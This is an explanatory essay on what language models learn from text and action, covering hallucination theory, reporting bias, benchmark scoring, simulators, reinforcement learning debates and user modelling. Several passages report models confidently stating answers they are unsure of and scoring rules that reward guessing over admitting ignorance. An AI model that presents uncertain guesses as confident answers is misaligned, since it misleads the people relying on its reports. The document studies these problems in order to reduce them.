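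About two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related categories. The target category rose more than all its relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. These models therefore match much better on the general kind of thing than on the specific one, which supports Koepke and colleagues. People chose the 1,000 categories, so the vision models learned a human way of dividing up the world, even though they learned it without any text. DINOv2, which learned without categories, did not match language models in this way, although it does match them on neighbours.

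These results show that models organise things in partly similar ways. Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that this similarity alone can't establish what a model's states represent, since states can also correlate with things they don't represent.

### From concepts to a particular scene

The studies of colour words, ratings and alignment all concern how sensory concepts relate to one another. Perceiving a particular scene also requires information about that scene, which a text-only model has only if someone writes it down.

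In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave text-only Qwen3 models a caption, told them to imagine seeing or hearing what it described, and averaged their internal states over the continuation they wrote. Telling the largest model to imagine seeing made its states more similar to those of a vision model and less similar to those of a model trained on sounds. Telling it to imagine hearing had the opposite effect.

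When the model was given the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya" without being told to imagine seeing the dish, it wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. When told to imagine seeing it, the model described fried rice and an omelette, and the nearest neighbours became other dishes. Adding random visual words to captions reduced the similarity to the vision model, so the visual details had to suit the subject.

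The model described what the dish usually looks like and did not perceive the one in the photo, despite the paper's title. If the cook had left out the omelette, the model could not have known. Its knowledge of typical appearances is still useful. In another test, a vision model wrote captions for pictures, and a text-only model answered 2,334 yes-or-no questions about the pictures from the captions alone. The text-only model got 64.78% right with a neutral instruction and 67.14% when told to imagine seeing the picture.

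Giving a model images supplies the missing information, but the model may not use it. Xie and Alanwar tested six vision-language models on cases where the picture and the text disagreed. The models gave more weight to the more reliable source, but they adjusted less than an ideal observer would, and many of their answers copied the text. If the caption under a photo of Anna's blue kettle says the kettle is red, such a model may well answer "red" when asked its color.

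## Why models trained on text state falsehoods

In 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai and his fellow researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn.

Several things can lead a model to state a falsehood. The fact may be too rare in the training text to learn, or many people may have written down the same mistake. Truthful writers may have left out whatever seemed too obvious to mention. Developers may also have judged their models by tests that reward guessing. (One error can lead to more, by suggesting a careless author or by taking the model into situations its training didn't cover, but something has to cause the first one.)

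### Facts that appear only once

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that base models rarely misspell words or leave brackets unclosed. Spelling follows patterns that recur across millions of documents, but knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help a model predict the next person's, because birthdays follow no pattern.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this into a theorem by comparing writing statements with judging them. Take a set of plausible statements, of which $|V|$ are valid and $|E|$ are errors. Half the items in a test come from the training distribution, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors, and half are errors picked at random. The task is to tell which are valid. Any language model can take this test if we count it as judging a statement valid whenever it gives the statement a probability above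 $1/|E|$. Then

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}$ is the chance that the model writes an error and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test items it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the probability that they have in the training distribution.

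The proof covers two kinds of misjudgement. If the model judges an error valid, it gives that error a probability above $1/|E|$. The same error makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the rate of writing errors as to the rate of misjudgements. If the model judges valid statements invalid, it gives each of them a probability of at most $1/|E|$. A calibrated model still has to write the statements below this threshold, together, as often as they occur in text. The valid ones can take up at most $|V|/|E|$ of that probability, and the rest goes to errors.

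For someone the model has never read about, there is one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that spreads its probability evenly gives every date a probability below the threshold, so it misjudges all the valid items, which make up half the test. The bound then gives an error rate of at least $1 - 1/364$. The actual error rate for random guessing is $364/365$.

Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If $\delta$ weren't zero, raising or lowering the probabilities of all the above-threshold statements together would reduce the loss, and training would make that adjustment.

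To estimate how often a model will face a question about someone it has never read about, Kalai and colleagues use a method due to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher sees 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species that turned up only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else in it, about 20% of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays are missing from it altogether. For facts without any pattern, the paper proves that with a probability of at least 99%,

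$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate (20% in this example), $N$ is the number of training examples, and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. With perfect calibration, the bound is 19% for a billion examples but only about 8% for a million. The paper's summary, that 20% singletons mean at least 20% errors, is therefore an approximation for very large $N$. The paper also describes a calibrated learner whose error rate is about 20%, so the bound can't be much higher.

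The unavoidable errors concern people whose birthdays the model has never read, so the theorem holds even if the model remembers every birthday it has read once. Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove these errors, because a calibrated model writes "I don't know" only as often as the phrase appears in that text and names a date the rest of the time.

Rarity doesn't explain all invented facts. Authors list their publications on web pages, CVs and journal sites, yet language models are notorious for making up references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Three chatbots each gave a different wrong title for Kalai's dissertation. A model can also be badly suited to a question. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three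 Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, probably because it receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the letters and correctly counted one.

### Mistakes that many people share

Many people write, wrongly, that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A model that predicts their writing well will repeat the claim. Seeing the claim more often in training makes this problem worse, whereas a model that doesn't know someone's birthday would learn it from seeing the date more often.

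Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built TruthfulQA in 2021 to measure this effect. People answered 94% of its 817 questions truthfully, compared with the 58% that a model reached with the Professor Smith prompt. The largest models were generally the least truthful. Larger models did better on most other tests, so their lower truthfulness here was good evidence that they were reproducing human errors and not just failing to learn.

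Developers have since reduced the problem considerably. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training makes models repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories less often. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with an AI model durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The internet contains debunkings as well as myths, so post-training only has to make the model favour the debunkings it has already learned. An error that nobody has corrected in writing would be much harder to fix this way.

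A model that samples its answers in proportion to what people believe will sometimes state misconceptions that only a minority holds. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) give an example based on a 2022 survey of American adults, in which about 80% believe the Earth is round, 10% believe it is flat and 10% are unsure. A model that reproduced these proportions would tell one user in ten, with full confidence, that the Earth is flat. Wagner and Abend prefer a single answer that describes the division of opinion and mentions the scientific evidence. Most people who ask about the Earth's shape probably just want to be told it is round, but either answer is better than an opinion drawn at random.

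### True statements that add up to a false picture

A model trained only on text by honest, well-informed writers could still misjudge how common things are, because people mention what is notable and leave out what everyone knows. Researchers call this reporting bias. Wagner and Abend cite a 2021 study by Paik and colleagues that found language models were biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom say that a banana is yellow.

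Suppose that 95% of bananas are yellow and 5% are green, and that writers mention the colour of 1% of the yellow ones and 40% of the green ones. (These figures are invented.) Among bananas whose colour someone mentions, the share of green ones is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.40}{0.05 \times 0.40 + 0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 0.68$$

Although every writer told the truth, a model that predicts their text perfectly will describe a banana as green about 68% of the time when it mentions a colour. More text of the same kind would only make that estimate more exact.

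Other kinds of text, such as picture books and encyclopedias, can correct this bias by stating that bananas are yellow. The same model might therefore answer a direct question correctly and then put a green banana in the next story it writes. The story would be a fair imitation of how people write, and it becomes an error only if someone treats the model's word frequencies as a measure of how common green bananas are.

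### When a token's probability is an event's probability

Wagner and Abend use a biased coin to explain when this reading of the frequencies is legitimate. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the ideal probability of the word "heads" depends on the purpose of the text.

| Task | Ideal output |
|---|---|
| Continue an ordinary sentence about a coin toss | "Heads" as often as writers put it there |
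| Continue a report by someone who saw the toss and always reports it truthfully | "Heads" with probability 0.6 |
| Predict a toss that nobody has seen | "Heads" every time |
| State the chance of heads | "60%" |

Ordinary sentences are a poor guide to how a coin is weighted because people may write "heads" more readily than "tails". Wagner and Abend cite research showing that models favour heads even when told that the coin is fair. Asking a model to predict the flip has a different problem. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, someone who always predicts heads is right in 60% of cases, while someone who randomly predicts heads with 60% probability is right in only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$. A model trained to be right should therefore put all its probability on "heads", and that probability no longer shows how the coin is weighted.

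Token probabilities match event probabilities when the writers saw what happened, reported it faithfully and didn't pick which events to report. Different wordings of the same event, such as "heads" and "the coin landed on heads", also split its probability between them. If the writers didn't see the event, the probabilities would match only if the writers had correct estimates and chose their answers at random in proportion to those estimates, but people don't answer that way when they are trying to be right.

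On multiple-choice questions, the probability that GPT-4's base model gave to an answer letter closely matched how often that letter was correct, according to graphs from OpenAI that Kalai and colleagues reprint. This probably still comes from predicting text, because exam papers and quiz sites usually print the correct answer after the question, so predicting the next letter usually means predicting the correct answer. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, as one would expect when training rewards the model for giving its best answer.

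Wagner and Abend conclude that many findings of "overconfidence" compare a model's token probabilities with its chance of being right, though the two were never supposed to be equal. If a model assigns a date a 30% chance of being someone's birthday and no other date is more likely, it should name that date every time it is asked for its best answer. The token probability is then close to 1, while the chance of being right is 0.3. They recommend asking the model to state its confidence in words or numbers instead. They admit that models' stated probabilities are often badly calibrated too, but cite a 2023 finding that these were better than estimates from token probabilities. Further training could improve the stated probabilities without changing the purpose of the model's word frequencies.

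### Exams that reward guessing

A test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know" rewards guessing. A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it scores about 0.003 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, might still rate "I don't know" below an answer containing factual errors.

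They illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models' results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many false answers. When the researchers told both models that only right answers would count and that they should guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's error rate rose to 76.7%. Only about one in ten of its extra answers was right, so withholding them had been reasonable.

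Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rules in each question. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, a model that is right with probability $p$ gains by answering only when

$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

so a penalty of 1 point makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, 3 points above 75% and 9 points above 90%.

They also tested a safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice, compared its two answers, and declined to answer if they disagreed. When the questions didn't include the scoring rules, the safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14%, but its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. The other three models lost accuracy as well. When the questions included the scoring rules, the safeguard improved the scores at every penalty. Without it, all four models scored below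 zero when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything.

The experiment shows that a developer who chooses between systems by accuracy will reject a useful safeguard. It doesn't show how much of today's guessing comes from such choices, because nobody retrained a model under different scoring. Fine-tuning may also contribute, regardless of leaderboards. A 2024 study by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on facts new to it could reduce hallucinations at first and increase them later. One plausible reason for the increase is that such examples train the model to state things it has no basis for.

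### Whether imitation is to blame

The criticism that imitation leads to falsehoods is largely correct for base models. People who write "she was born on" usually know the date, and people rarely write about birthdays they don't know. A model that gives dates as often as people do must therefore guess dates for people whose birthdays it doesn't know, much as the imitator in the game of boxes picked a box without knowing where the prize was. The theorem applies to any system that fits the distribution of text, however it generates sentences, so predicting one word at a time isn't the cause.

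But the theorem contains the term $\delta$, so a system can escape the bound by being miscalibrated in a useful way. Kalai and colleagues describe a system built from a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It outputs "I don't know" for anything else, so it never hallucinates, but it can't do much. They cite other theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones. Avoiding all falsehoods limits what a model can output, though little is lost when the questions are about strangers' birthdays.

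Learning to imitate text also gives a model much of what it needs to abstain when it is uncertain. Asked for Einstein's birthday, a calibrated base model puts most of its probability on one date, but for a person it has no information about, it spreads the probability over many dates. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that models' own assessments and internal activations help predict whether their answers are correct. Post-training then has to teach the model to say "I don't know" when it is uncertain, which is a smaller task than teaching it every birthday.

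The same signal is much less useful against a misconception that the model has read thousands of times, because the model will be confident in it. The remedy for a falsehood therefore depends on its cause.

| Cause | Answering twice and comparing | Looking it up |
|---|---|---|
| Rare facts | Catches most random guesses | Works if someone has published the fact |
| Shared mistakes | Usually misses them | Works if the source isn't repeating the mistake |
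| Reporting bias | Usually misses it | Works if someone has counted |
| Grading that rewards guesses | Cuts errors, but also lowers accuracy | Leaves a reason to guess when the search fails |

Asking a model the same question twice and comparing the answers catches most random guesses. Two random guesses at a birthday, for example, agree about once in 365 tries. But if a model repeats a misconception 90% of the time, both answers will state it 81% of the time and pass the check.

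### How often current models are wrong

The best recent figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis. It measures both what models can recall and whether they abstain when they don't know. The original version had 6,000 questions on subjects including law, health, business and software. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining to answer scores zero. The total is scaled to run from −100 to 100. At the launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above zero, so they were wrong nearly as often as they were right.

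Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 still scores 67 at its highest setting, with 79% of its answers right. Subtracting the score from that percentage gives about 12% wrong, and the other 9% or so are partial answers and refusals. Across 86 models, scores on the published questions differed from scores on the secret ones by an average of only 0.2 points, so memorising the published questions probably isn't why models do well.

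Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't right:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

When Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one roughly 12 times out of 21, or a little over half the time. It gives few wrong answers overall mainly because it has the right answer so often.

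Google's models have gone the other way, from a high hallucination rate to a low one. Gemini 3 Flash had a rate of 91% on the earlier version of the test, though TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* explains that this doesn't mean 91% of its answers were false. Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, now have the lowest rate, at 4%. Wrong answers can therefore make up at most about 4% of their responses, a third of Claude Fable 5.2's share. But their net scores are lower than Claude Fable 5.2's, so they must have answered fewer than about 69% of the questions correctly. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by comparison, has the next lowest, at 8%, and a program that always answered "I don't know" would have a rate of zero.

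The better model depends on how much harm a mistake would do. For a pub quiz, Claude Fable 5.2 is the obvious choice. For drug doses, a model that declines more often could be safer, as long as someone then looks up the answer. The figures measure recall on difficult questions, so we can't infer from them how often an assistant that searches the web misleads people who ask everyday questions.

Abstention doesn't improve steadily from one model to the next. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered without looking anything up. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. In tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. More training text wouldn't necessarily fix that, because the model was already uncertain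 and its answers didn't show it.

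## What models gain from acting and seeing the results

A model that isn't sure whether a program works can guess, abstain or run the program. Running it produces information that may not be in the model's training text. Developers now have models act like this during training and in use, but researchers disagree about whether acting teaches models new things about the world or, as Pachocki holds, mostly draws out what they already learned in pretraining.

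What a model gains from acting and seeing the results probably depends on what there is to learn. If nobody has written about how a certain website responds to an impossible date, a model can't learn it by reading. But a model that struggles with competition mathematics may already have read everything it needs and only lack practice in using it.

### Predicting the results of one's own actions

An agent trained to copy experts never sees what would have happened if the expert had done something else. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, let models find out:

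1. Take a recorded expert session, such as booking a flight, and stop at each step.
2. Have the model propose several actions that the expert didn't take.
3. Carry out each action and record the response, which might be an error message.
4. Train the model to predict these responses, then train it on the expert's actions as usual.

The loss in the prediction stage is

$$-\sum \ln p_\theta(s' \mid s, a)$$

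where $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the action and $s'$ is the text that came back. This is ordinary next-token prediction, but developers often mask such responses from the loss, and here they are what the model learns to predict. It needs no reward, which is useful because a website rarely tells an agent whether it filled in a form correctly.

In a variant called self-reflection, the model compares the results of its own action and the expert's, and explains in writing why the expert's action was better. For example, it might write that a $15 blue shirt is a better choice than a $30 red one because the shopper has a budget of $20. The model then learns to write the explanation followed by the expert's action.

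The table gives success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on five of the eight benchmarks.

| Task | Copying experts | Predicting results first | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in text (ALFWorld) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| Science experiments in text (ScienceWorld) | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| Planning a trip (TravelPlanner) | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
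| Tasks on realistic websites (WebArena-Lite) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

Both methods beat copying on all eight benchmarks with all three models tested, by between 0.6 and 18.4 points. On WebShop, an eighth of the expert sessions was enough to beat a model that had copied all of them.

The researchers also had a model write reasons for the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to. Training on these reasons lowered the WebShop score from 47.3% to 25.0%. The model therefore needed to see the results, and extra reasoning alone didn't help. This is good evidence that acting gave the model something it didn't already have.

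But the model departs from the expert's path for only one step at a time, so it doesn't learn to recover from a long series of mistakes. Reinforcement learning can teach that, and the researchers added it on three benchmarks. Afterward, models with early experience did better than those that had only copied experts. Models trained with reinforcement learning alone did worst, and their training was unstable, which supports Patel's argument that reinforcement learning needs a good starting point.

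### Language models as simulators

A model that can predict how a website will respond could also be used in place of the website. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this. Its simulator reads the history of a session and an agent's latest action, then must reproduce the real environment's next observation word for word. The results allow a rough comparison between what pretrained models already know and what they learn from records of interaction.

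| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

Fine-tuning on tens of thousands of recorded sessions made a small model much better at this than a leading model of 2025. Some of the improvement is only in wording, because a simulator gets no credit for describing the right room in the wrong words. Claude improved sharply on text adventures after seeing three examples, which suggests that it already knew a good deal about how such games work and mainly needed to see the format.

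The fine-tuned model, Qwen, hadn't taken any of the actions itself. In four of the five environments, GPT-4o acted and Qwen learned by predicting the text of the transcripts. We would expect this from Zhu's argument about recorded actions and observations. Someone has to act to produce the records, but the model that learns from them doesn't have to. Internet text, however, seldom contains thousands of complete sessions with the same shop.

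A simulator also has to stay accurate over many steps. Li and colleagues had agents complete tasks inside the simulator, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. On the household tasks, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as agents working directly in the real environment. On WebShop the figure was 67%, mostly because the simulator couldn't predict the shop's search results. Starting the simulator with real search results raised the figure for GPT-4o from 56% to nearly 100%.

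The simulator was also less reliable for weaker agents, which did things GPT-4o rarely did. In the science environment, training the simulator on sessions from several agents instead of just GPT-4o raised the figure for GPT-4o-mini from 49% to 81%. Othello-GPT likewise learned the board better from random games than from expert ones.

Even an imperfect simulator can help a model before it takes an irreversible step. When GPT-4o could check a WebShop purchase in the simulator up to 50 times before paying, its success rate rose from 29% to 37%.

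### Reading the rules instead of discovering them

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes simulators like these from world models written as programs, where running the code determines what happens next. When an environment is already a program, an agent may be able to read its rules. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the source code of game and robot simulations and had it write programs to control the players and robots. Astra could test a program, study its failures and revise it without further training.

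Astra's programs beat a standard reinforcement learning method on 15 of 16 tasks, usually after far less practice. In one game, the player has to find a key and open a door. Astra reached an 80% success rate after 1,789 steps. DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system that builds its own world model, needed 400,000.

The researchers then withheld the source code, leaving Astra with a description of each task, the documentation for the controls and the results of its own attempts. Its average score fell on eight tasks, rose on three and stayed the same on five. Even without the code, it beat the standard method on 15 of the 16 tasks.

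Astra needed to see the results of its work. Its first program for a two-legged robot let the torso get ahead of the supporting foot, and the robot fell over. After examining the failures, Astra lowered a speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22, and in the run shown, the robot walked until time ran out.

Source code helped most when Astra couldn't experiment. In a simulated kitchen, it had to write a program from recordings, few of which showed the whole task. Its programs completed all four jobs in 3% of runs without the source code and 92% with it.

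Astra's own training included a lot of reinforcement learning, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary. Astra had also been trained on a great deal of text, while the learners it was compared with started with almost nothing. In simulated StarCraft battles, its programs made units retreat between shots and concentrate their fire on one enemy, tactics that human players have discussed online for years. On tasks that require precise movement, such as simulated running, its programs did worse than established methods, averaging 59.9 points against 80.6 for the best method that learned from the same data.

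### The dispute over checkable tasks

The debate over whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new has mostly concerned mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The model writes many solutions to a problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This greatly improves scores, but the base model might have found the same solutions with more attempts.

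Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves the easier one in 10% of its attempts and the harder one in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easier one in 90% of its attempts but never solves the harder one.

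| Attempts per problem | Base model, average pass@k | Trained model, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for anyone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the test.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes good solutions more likely without adding new kinds of reasoning.

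Lucky guesses could inflate a base model's score over many attempts, so the researchers read its solutions to the hardest questions it had answered. On a set of school mathematics problems, 24 of 25 such questions had at least one solution with correct reasoning. Guessing is even less likely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did extend what the model could solve. Distillation is a form of imitation, so in this comparison models learned new reasoning from imitation but not from results, the opposite of what one would expect from Sutton's argument.

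*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this is a weakness of the standard method, not of reinforcement learning in general. If all of a model's attempts at a problem fail, there is nothing to reward. With 16 attempts and a 1 in 1,000 chance of success on each, that happens more than 98% of the time. The model therefore learns least from the problems just beyond its ability. According to the paper, training needs some outside structure, such as a curriculum, before the model can learn from rewards on those problems.

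*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined what reinforcement learning changes by comparing a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with a version trained by reinforcement learning. On 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. This affected about 4% of tokens, yet the success rate rose to 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain.

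Some of those choices were simple. The trained model usually began its solutions with "Alright", and making the base model do the same raised its score to 13.2%. Inserting words like "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce the rest of the gain, nor did a sampling method that favours solutions to which the base model already assigns high probability. In one problem, two families of solutions overlapped, and only the trained model checked for this.

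These results support Pachocki's view that pretraining supplies most of the ability, since the base model wrote 96% of the tokens. But most tokens in a solution are easy to predict once the approach is settled, and even two mathematicians of very different ability would agree on most of them. Much of the skill is in knowing when to check for an overlap, which accounts for little of the text.

Whether to call that skill new also depends on how long the task is. Suppose a task requires 20 good decisions in a row and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will succeed about once in a million attempts. If training raises the rate for each decision to 95%, the model will succeed 36% of the time. Training has then made a practically impossible task feasible, even though the base model could already make each decision correctly some of the time.

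The models Yue and colleagues studied were small by current standards, and later systems have solved problems that people hadn't. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. That proof wasn't in any training text, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because Astra's abilities come from both pretraining and reinforcement learning. A fair test would give Astra's base model a great many attempts at the same problem.

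### A theorem about capable agents

In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a world model, however it was trained. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The chance of moving from one state to another depends only on the current state and action, and doesn't change over time. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ smaller goals, and the agent's probability of reaching each such goal must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

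Under these assumptions, the agent's choices reveal the probability $p$ that an action in one state leads to another. The error in the estimate $\hat p$ is at most

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a kettle has a faulty switch that works 80% of the time. The agent has to press it 100 times and choose one of two goals, "the switch works at most $k$ times" or "the switch works more than $k$ times". A perfect agent picks whichever is more likely. As $k$ increases, the agent changes its choice when $k$ is around 80, which reveals the probability. An imperfect agent may change its choice further from 80, so the estimate is rougher. With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound guarantees an error of at most 0.06.

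According to a companion result, an agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need such a model. The taxi networks that found good routes with an impossible map don't contradict the theorem, because they failed after detours and so couldn't reliably reach a wide range of goals.

The theorem makes strong assumptions, including that the agent can see everything in its environment, which nobody can do in Anna's kitchen. Language-model agents also still fail at many long tasks, which makes the bound loose. "Contain" means only that someone could work out the model from the agent's choices; a probe might not find it inside the network. Most importantly, the theorem applies equally to agents that learned from text and agents that learned by acting, so it suggests that very capable agents have world models but doesn't show where they got them.

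### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a system can learn an unfamiliar world by acting in it. Each of its games is a small turn-based world with no instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. When the benchmark launched earlier in 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, as Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*.

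ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, Astra scored 62.7% under the standard test conditions, which let it carry forward only the notes it wrote. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, which preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. On the same benchmark, OpenAI lists 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5.

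Astra also learned efficiently. With OpenAI's software, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games. The human figures come from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize didn't select for skill at puzzles.

During the games, Astra kept short notes on the rules, the positions of objects and its plans. One note read "P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote programs for a maze game with moving guards, including one that compared its predictions with its observations. This is a world model by the definition used throughout this dispute, and Astra built it from the results of its own actions.

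Most of the games in the main test are not public, so Astra is unlikely to have read their rules. It was therefore learning something new about the world as it played. But it had already learned a lot from pretraining and reinforcement learning, including general ideas about mazes, switches and enemies, and how to form and test hypotheses. We can't tell from the scores how much of this came from pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning.

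ARC Prize itself doesn't consider Astra's result proof of general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of life. The 99.9% run also cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize estimates that the energy a player's brain uses per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

### Learning that lasts

Astra's success is strong evidence that a language model can learn from the consequences of its actions. But Astra learned within its context, with no change to its weights, and Sutton demands an agent that keeps learning for as long as it operates.

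Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on what the model retained. At the low reasoning setting, it scored 17.5% under the standard conditions and 98.0% with OpenAI's software. The weights were the same, but the model had different information available at each move.

Developers are extending this kind of memory. In OpenAI's programming tool Codex, Astra can keep notes after its context fills up and search earlier parts of its work. It can also save a skill as a program, as it did for the walking robot. Notes and programs can last indefinitely, so a system can learn something and use it months later even if its weights are frozen.

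Whether this would satisfy Sutton depends on what the agent has to learn. It can easily note that a client hates phone calls. It is harder to write down how to judge that client's mood or keep a running robot balanced, and Astra's programs did worst at precise movement. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are too short to show whether notes are enough. A better test would keep two agents in the same job for months, one with notes alone and the other with notes and regular updates to its weights, and check whether the second improves at things the first can't write down.

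## What models infer about whoever is writing to them

An assistant can save a note that a client hates phone calls, but it also infers things about the client that nobody has told it. Suppose Anna writes, "kettle's furred up again, any tips? got a little one so nothing nasty". Most readers would guess that she is a British parent who wants a short answer, though she hasn't mentioned her country or said outright that she has a child.

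Training favours such guesses at two stages. In pretraining, working out what sort of person wrote the first half of a message helps a model predict the second half, as with the careful and careless authors. Fine-tuning usually leaves the user's words out of the loss, but the right reply still depends on who wrote them. If the assistant in the example dialogues recommends one descaler to a chemist and another to the parent of a toddler, a model that can tell the two users apart will predict the replies better. A model's internal representation of the person writing to it is called its user model.

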